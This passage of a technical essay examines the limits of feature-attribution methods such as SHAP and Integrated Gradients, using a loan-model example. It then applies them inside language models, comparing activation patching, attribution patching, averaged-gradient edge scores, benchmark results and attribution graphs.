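The proof for SmoothGrad uses the fact that the average of a set of numbers is the single number closest to them in squared error. The linear model that best matches the slopes at many noisy inputs therefore has the average slope as its coefficient. The same argument applies to Integrated Gradients, with slopes taken along the line from zero to the input. Its coefficients are multiplied by the features because the linear model describes the effect of the scaling factor, not of the feature.

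Their no-free-lunch theorem states that if an explanation fits the model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. The proof takes the input where the explanation's error is largest and constructs a neighbourhood that reaches from x to that input.

For incomes from 0 to 120, the loan model's income term rises from 0 to 0.30 at an income of 60 and then stays flat. The best-fitting straight line is off by as much as 0.075, so d is 0.075 under absolute error. The gradient at 80 describes the term perfectly above 60 but is off by 0.30 at an income of zero. The theorem is uninformative if the model is linear, because d is then zero.

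This result is weak by itself, since few people would expect one straight line to describe a curve everywhere. The user may also not care about the neighbourhood where the explanation fails. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is more damaging because it shows that complete and linear methods fail in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

More usefully, the framework replaces the question of which method is best with the question of which changes to the input the user cares about. The experiments support this. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on life expectancy data from the World Health Organization, then altered the features that each method rated least important and counted a smaller change in the output as better. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they set these features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best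 when they added noise instead. Kernel SHAP's rank also depended on the metric in Gajewski and colleagues' comparison.

Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that recovers the model exactly when the model is linear. For continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this. The other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients also recovers linear models if that multiplication is dropped, but this isn't much help to the loan applicant. With a baseline of zero, it would return the average slope between 0 and 80, 0.00375 per thousand, even though a raise would still achieve nothing. Recovering linear models is a sensible minimum requirement, but it doesn't show how a method behaves on nonlinear models.

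*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution relative to a question that the user states as a family of interventions and a tolerance. The attribution must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and the model must have been trained on, or regularised for, the altered inputs. The second condition excludes evidence from inputs such as an applicant with a credit score of zero, where the model's behaviour is mostly accidental.

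Stating the question this precisely often makes the attribution unnecessary. If the applicant wants to know about a raise of 10, the lender can run the model at an income of 90. An approximation is useful when there are too many possible changes to try, or when someone wants a single summary of all of them.

### What one explanation can reveal

Günther and colleagues prove limits that apply beyond feature attributions. They call an explanation informative, as before, if it makes the set of models that remain possible less complex. Their main results assume bounded models and a data distribution with a density:

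| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate |
| Marginal SHAP | Decision trees of any depth, and additive models built from them | Trees of limited depth, given a large enough sample |
| Rule that holds for most inputs it covers | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth, given a large enough sample |
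| Rule that holds for all inputs it covers | | Trees of any depth |
| Some input with a different decision | Trees of any depth, and all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth, given a large enough sample |
| The nearest input with a different decision | | Trees of any depth, and all continuous functions |

SHAP fails on deep trees because its values at x depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep tree can fit any finite sample of other people with leaves so small that they avoid all those inputs and barely affect the average. The SHAP values at x therefore don't limit the tree's predictions for anyone else. The result for additive models holds even though SHAP is exact there, because an exact value at an income of 80 doesn't limit the value at 81 if the curve can jump anywhere. The SHAP curve in the lenders'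 table is useful only if the user has enough points on it and knows that it doesn't jump between them.

The positive result for shallow trees is no reason to trust the individual SHAP values of a shallow tree. Its proof uses only completeness, by which anyone who knows f(x) and the sum of the attributions can compute the model's average output. By this argument, a method that gave the whole difference between f(x) and the average output to the first feature in the list would be just as informative.

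An uninformative explanation can still be useful. If the lender tells the rejected applicant that it would have approved the same application with a debt of 15, the explanation is an input with a different decision, which counts as uninformative for continuous functions. But it is true and exactly what the applicant needs. Günther and colleagues' definition concerns what people can learn from an explanation about the model as a whole. They defend this by pointing out that explanation methods probe the model at other inputs, and they describe informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation. The example suggests that it isn't necessary for someone who only wants to know about one change.

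The explanations that are informative even for very large classes describe a whole region. For the lender that approves at 0.55, the rule "anyone with a credit score of at most 700 and a debt of at least 20 is rejected" has no exceptions, so an applicant it covers can conclude that no raise would help. It is hard to establish that a rule has no exceptions. If 3,000 random applicants covered by the rule were all rejected, one could be 95% confident that exceptions are rarer than about one in 1,000. By the definition, a rule with even that many exceptions is uninformative for deep trees, because a tree can put the exceptions in tiny leaves anywhere in the region, though most users would still find the rule useful. It is similarly hard to guarantee that an input is the nearest one with a different decision, and Günther and colleagues note that practical software returns an input that is merely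 close.

They conclude that it is hard to imagine current methods being appropriate for auditing and regulation, including under the European Union's AI Act, unless developers supply further information. That conclusion is fair for a person who receives only one explanation, but it is less of an obstacle for a regulator who can run the model.

### Explanations with an error bound

Developers can supply some of that information with the explanation. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one that comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within it. They prove that locally stable gradients are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes, although gradients alone are not.

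A user can turn these numbers into a prediction. If the slope at x is c, the effect of a change t within the radius differs from ct by at most Mt²/2. Suppose a lender with a smooth model reports a slope of 0.005 per thousand for an applicant's income, and guarantees that the slope changes by at most M = 0.0002 per thousand for incomes within 10 thousand of the present one. A raise of 10 thousand then increases the output by between 0.04 and 0.06. This answers the applicant's question, with a margin of error and without access to the model, but the applicant has to trust the lender's value of M.

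*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves bounds on the errors of explanations whose features are concepts extracted from inside a network. Its experiments show that completeness contributes little to accuracy. The additivity error was below 0.00002 for all three attribution functions tested, but the fidelity error of the concept-based explanation was about 6 on the scores being explained, so the attributions added up almost exactly to the wrong total.

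The paper estimates its own constant M as the largest ratio among sampled pairs of nearby points, which can only underestimate the true value. The loan applicant's margin of error could be too small for the same reason if the lender had measured M on a sample. If the slope changed by up to 0.001 per thousand somewhere between the sampled incomes, the guaranteed range for a raise of 10 would widen from 0.04–0.06 to 0–0.10, and the applicant could no longer be sure that the raise would help.

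## The axioms applied inside language models

The lender's margin of error depended on income being able to change gradually, and words can't change that way. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into an embedding before it computes anything else. Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A user can ask what the model would do if the second "John" were "Sally", but it makes no sense to ask about making "John" slightly closer to "Sally".

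Researchers also apply attribution to a network's internal parts, whose values change gradually. One of the 2017 axioms points to a failure in this setting, which researchers have since measured.

### Tokens as features

To use Integrated Gradients on text, a developer moves every embedding in a straight line from its baseline to its actual value. Adding up the attributions of the numbers in an embedding gives one attribution per token. The points in between match no text. As Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, one can blend two prompts as embeddings but not as strings.

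Integrated Gradients evaluates a language model at embeddings that match no real token. The model isn't trained at these points, so its behaviour there is largely accidental, but it affects the attributions. Suppose a prompt has two positions, each holding one of two tokens with embeddings 0 and 1. The models x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² give the same output for all four possible prompts. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the attributions at (1, 1) are (½, ½) for x₁x₂ and (1/3, 2/3) for x₁x₂². Implementation invariance still holds for functions of the embeddings, but these models compute the same function of the text and get different attributions. Shapley values computed by swapping whole tokens are (½, ½) for both models because they use only the four real prompts.

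The zero-embedding baseline of the 2017 paper has a similar problem, since the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the prompt and its output for an input that corresponds to no text. Studies of language models' internal workings usually compare the prompt with a second prompt that differs in a word or two, such as the one with "Sally", so both ends of the path are real texts, although the points between them are not.

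The theorem about guessing needs features with more than a few values, and a position in a prompt can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof would carry over to such discrete features with heavier notation, but they do not write it out. If the baseline has "the" where the prompt has "John", the misleading pair is two models that depend only on the word in that position. They agree on "John" and on "the", and so share an attribution, but respond to "Sally" in opposite ways.

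The problem disappears if the baseline is the prompt with "Sally". By completeness, the attributions then add up to the exact effect of the swap.

### Replacing an activation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. In its standard experiment, activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, replace one internal activation in the first run with its value from the second, and record how much the output changes. This measures the effect of setting a component to its baseline value, which the theorem about guessing does not cover. Sensitivity(a) and completeness are reasonable requirements here, because a method is wrong if it gives almost no attribution to a component whose replacement changes the output.

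Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. If a component has the value a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, the estimate is

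estimated effect = (a′ − a) × (slope of the output in a, measured at a)

Estimating the effects of all the components takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Apart from its sign, the estimate is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline, so it should fail where the gradient fails.

Attention is one such place. An attention head converts a list of scores into weights that add up to 1, and these weights set how much it reads from each earlier token. If only one score s changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, w = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), with s measured relative to the other scores. The curve is nearly flat when w is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the output is w, and s is 6 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Replacing the first prompt's score with the second's lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.500.

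| Method | Estimated change in w |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (exact) | −0.498 |
| Attribution patching | −0.015 |
| One gradient plus a correction for curvature | −0.059 |
| Average of five gradients between the two scores | −0.349 |
| Five steps, each with a gradient and a correction for curvature | −0.488 |

Attribution patching underestimates the effect by a factor of 34. This severely violates completeness, the axiom that constrains the size of an attribution. It does not strictly violate Sensitivity(a), because the curve is never completely flat and the estimate is not exactly zero.

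Attribution patching strictly violates Sensitivity(a) when the researcher measures the effect by KL divergence, which is how far the patched model's distribution over next words has moved from the original. The divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, when nothing has changed, so its slope there is also zero. Hanna and colleagues note that attribution patching therefore cannot use this measure, because every component would get a score of zero. The restriction matters because, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), researchers typically judge the results by this same divergence.

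Kramár and colleagues found the attention problem in Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt pair about the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, they ranked the largest model's components by their true and estimated effects. Many of the important components that attribution patching ranked low were queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores, and patching them changed the attention weights a great deal. Missed components are a worse problem than false alarms because a researcher can check the highest-ranked components by activation patching but will never look at those ranked near the bottom.

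They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes and gives the exact answer in the example above. It does not help with the other failure they describe, which can occur when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can make the total look close to zero. To address this, they repeat the backward pass with one layer's contribution removed each time and average the absolute values of the results.

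*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and reports estimates closer to those of activation patching. This supports the argument that such rules are useful for answering questions about neurons.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna and colleagues instead adapt Integrated Gradients to score edges, the connections along which one component's output feeds into another. They multiply the change in the sending component's activation by the average of the receiving component's gradient over five blends of the two prompts' embeddings.

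Averaging an activation's gradient along the path between two prompts, then multiplying by the activation's total change, borrows from Integrated Gradients but loses completeness. Suppose an internal activation is z = x², the output is z², and x goes from 0 to 1 between the prompts. The output rises by 1. The gradient in z is 2z, which averages 2/3 along the path, and multiplying by the change in z, which is 1, gives a score of 2/3. The score falls short because z does not change at a constant rate as x does. The method for internal neurons that Lundstrom and colleagues build on multiplies each gradient by the rate of change of z at that point, and returns 1.

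Hanna and colleagues tested the scores by building circuits, small sets of edges meant to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. They chose the edges with a greedy search over the scores, gave the other edges their values from the second prompt, and measured how much of the original performance remained, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, and the tasks included completing a sentence with the right name and making a verb agree with its subject.

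For verb agreement, circuits from the single gradient recovered none of the performance until they had 1,000 edges. They tended to leave out the edge from the embeddings to the first feed-forward layer, and little else works without it. The averaged version included that edge. On a task about capitals and countries, the averaged version scored at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. On the task with names, both versions levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching passed 0.8.

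Hanna and colleagues found that averaging did not consistently reduce the error in the scores. The averaged scores correlated better with the true effects and matched the top 50 or so edges better, but the single gradient ranked the full set of edges more accurately. Most of those edges hardly matter, so the benefit of averaging seems to come from not missing a few crucial ones.

### The benchmark results

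*MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), compares such methods on four models and four kinds of task. Each method produces circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. One score, here called performance, averages the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that the circuits recover. It can exceed 1 because omitting components that reduce this preference can raise it above the full model's. The other score, here called distance, averages how far each circuit's share is from 1, above or below, so 0 is best. Random circuits have a distance of about 0.7.

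The table gives private test set results from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark. "Averaged" is the method of Hanna and colleagues with five steps.

| Task and model | Distance, single gradient | Distance, averaged | Performance, single gradient | Performance, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
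| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Names, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 3.20 |
| Names, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Science, easy, Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
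| Science, easy, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Science, hard, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The averaged version wins all 11 comparisons on performance. On distance, it wins four, ties four and loses three, though its gain for Qwen on names is large. The case for averaging is therefore weaker on distance, which is the better measure of whether a circuit describes what the model does. Some of the small differences may be noise, since the multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions.

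Exact patching of single edges does not always find the best circuits either. For Qwen on the names task, its circuits had a distance of 0.49, against 0.02 for those found with averaged gradients. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effect of removing one edge may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many. A method that tests one feature at a time would discard both features of max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), however accurately it estimated each feature's effect.

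Scores can also vary with the examples. One team in the competition found that some edges' average scores were positive on some samples of a task and negative on others, and it improved its circuits partly by dropping those edges.

### Measuring the error directly

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compare attribution patching's estimates with exact patching one component at a time. For the five attention heads with the largest true effects, they average the estimation errors and divide by the range of the true effects. Their integrated version moves one head's activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. This restores completeness, so with enough steps the result should equal the exact effect of the patch.

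For GPT-2 on the task with names, ten steps cut the error from 18.1% to 3.3%, as expected. Other results fit the theory less well. For Pythia with 410 million parameters on the same task, ten steps cut the error only from 22.3% to 17.3%, and with about four times the compute it was 18.8%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to an unusually large distance between the two activations. But extra steps should correct for that distance, so some of the error may come from something else, such as a mismatch between the path and the patch. For Gemma-2 2B on factual questions, the error was still 40.6% after ten steps, compared with 51.7% for the single gradient.

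They propose a correction that takes less computation, which adds the curvature term that the single gradient leaves out. In the attention example, this moves the estimate only from −0.015 to −0.059, but applying it in five steps gives −0.488. On GPT-2 with names, the five-step version had an error of 3.0%, about the same as the integrated gradient. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, they estimate that integrating head by head would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

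The method also gives a reliability score for spotting estimates that may be wrong. The score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first estimate, and it is about 3 in the attention example. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged ones were false alarms. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its score was 1.32, and the correction raised the head to 12th.

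The correction fails on the saturating function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against gradients. The function's slope and curvature are both zero at the input, so the corrected estimate is still zero.

Zhang and Wang identify a different source of error from Kramár and colleagues. They find that the curvature of the whole network is 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, with almost no correlation between the two, and conclude that most of the error arises further downstream. The two findings are compatible because queries and keys feed straight into the attention weights, where the nonlinearity is easy to locate and recompute, while a head's output passes through many later layers that can each add curvature.

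### Attribution graphs

In the attribution graphs that Anthropic published in 2025, contributions add up because the researchers change the model until they do. The nodes of a graph include the prompt's tokens, the model's output and features, which here means units in a substitute network trained to imitate some of the model's layers. Two changes make the sums exact on the prompt in question:

- The researchers freeze the attention patterns, so that every attention weight keeps the value it has on this prompt. Moving information from one token to another then only multiplies it by a constant.
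- They add error terms, each equal to the difference between what the real layer outputs on this prompt and what the substitute outputs.

The input to each feature is now a constant plus a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions don't interact, so the choice of path no longer matters. The sum is exact for the altered model, but it may not predict the effect of intervening on the real one.

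Frozen attention is the clearest case. Suppose a head's output is the attention weight w times a value of 2. If w is 0.998, the output is about 2, and the graph attributes all of it to the token that supplied the value. The token that set the attention score gets no attribution, because w is now a constant. If replacing that token with another word lowered the score from 6 to 0, the real output would fall to 1, but the graph would predict no change. Attribution patching at least gave that score a small attribution.

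An error term is also correct only for the prompt it was computed on. If the real layer outputs 1.0 and the substitute outputs 0.8, the error term is 0.2. If an intervention then lowers the substitute's output to 0.5, the graph predicts 0.7, but the real layer might output 0.9 or 0.3.

Even within the altered model, the contributions add up only at the input to a feature. Suppose a feature receives 3 from one node and 2 from another, and outputs the amount by which the total exceeds 4, or 0 if it doesn't. Its output is 1, and removing either node reduces it to 0. The two removals have the same effect, but treating the contributions as effects would suggest that the first node matters 1.5 times as much as the second.
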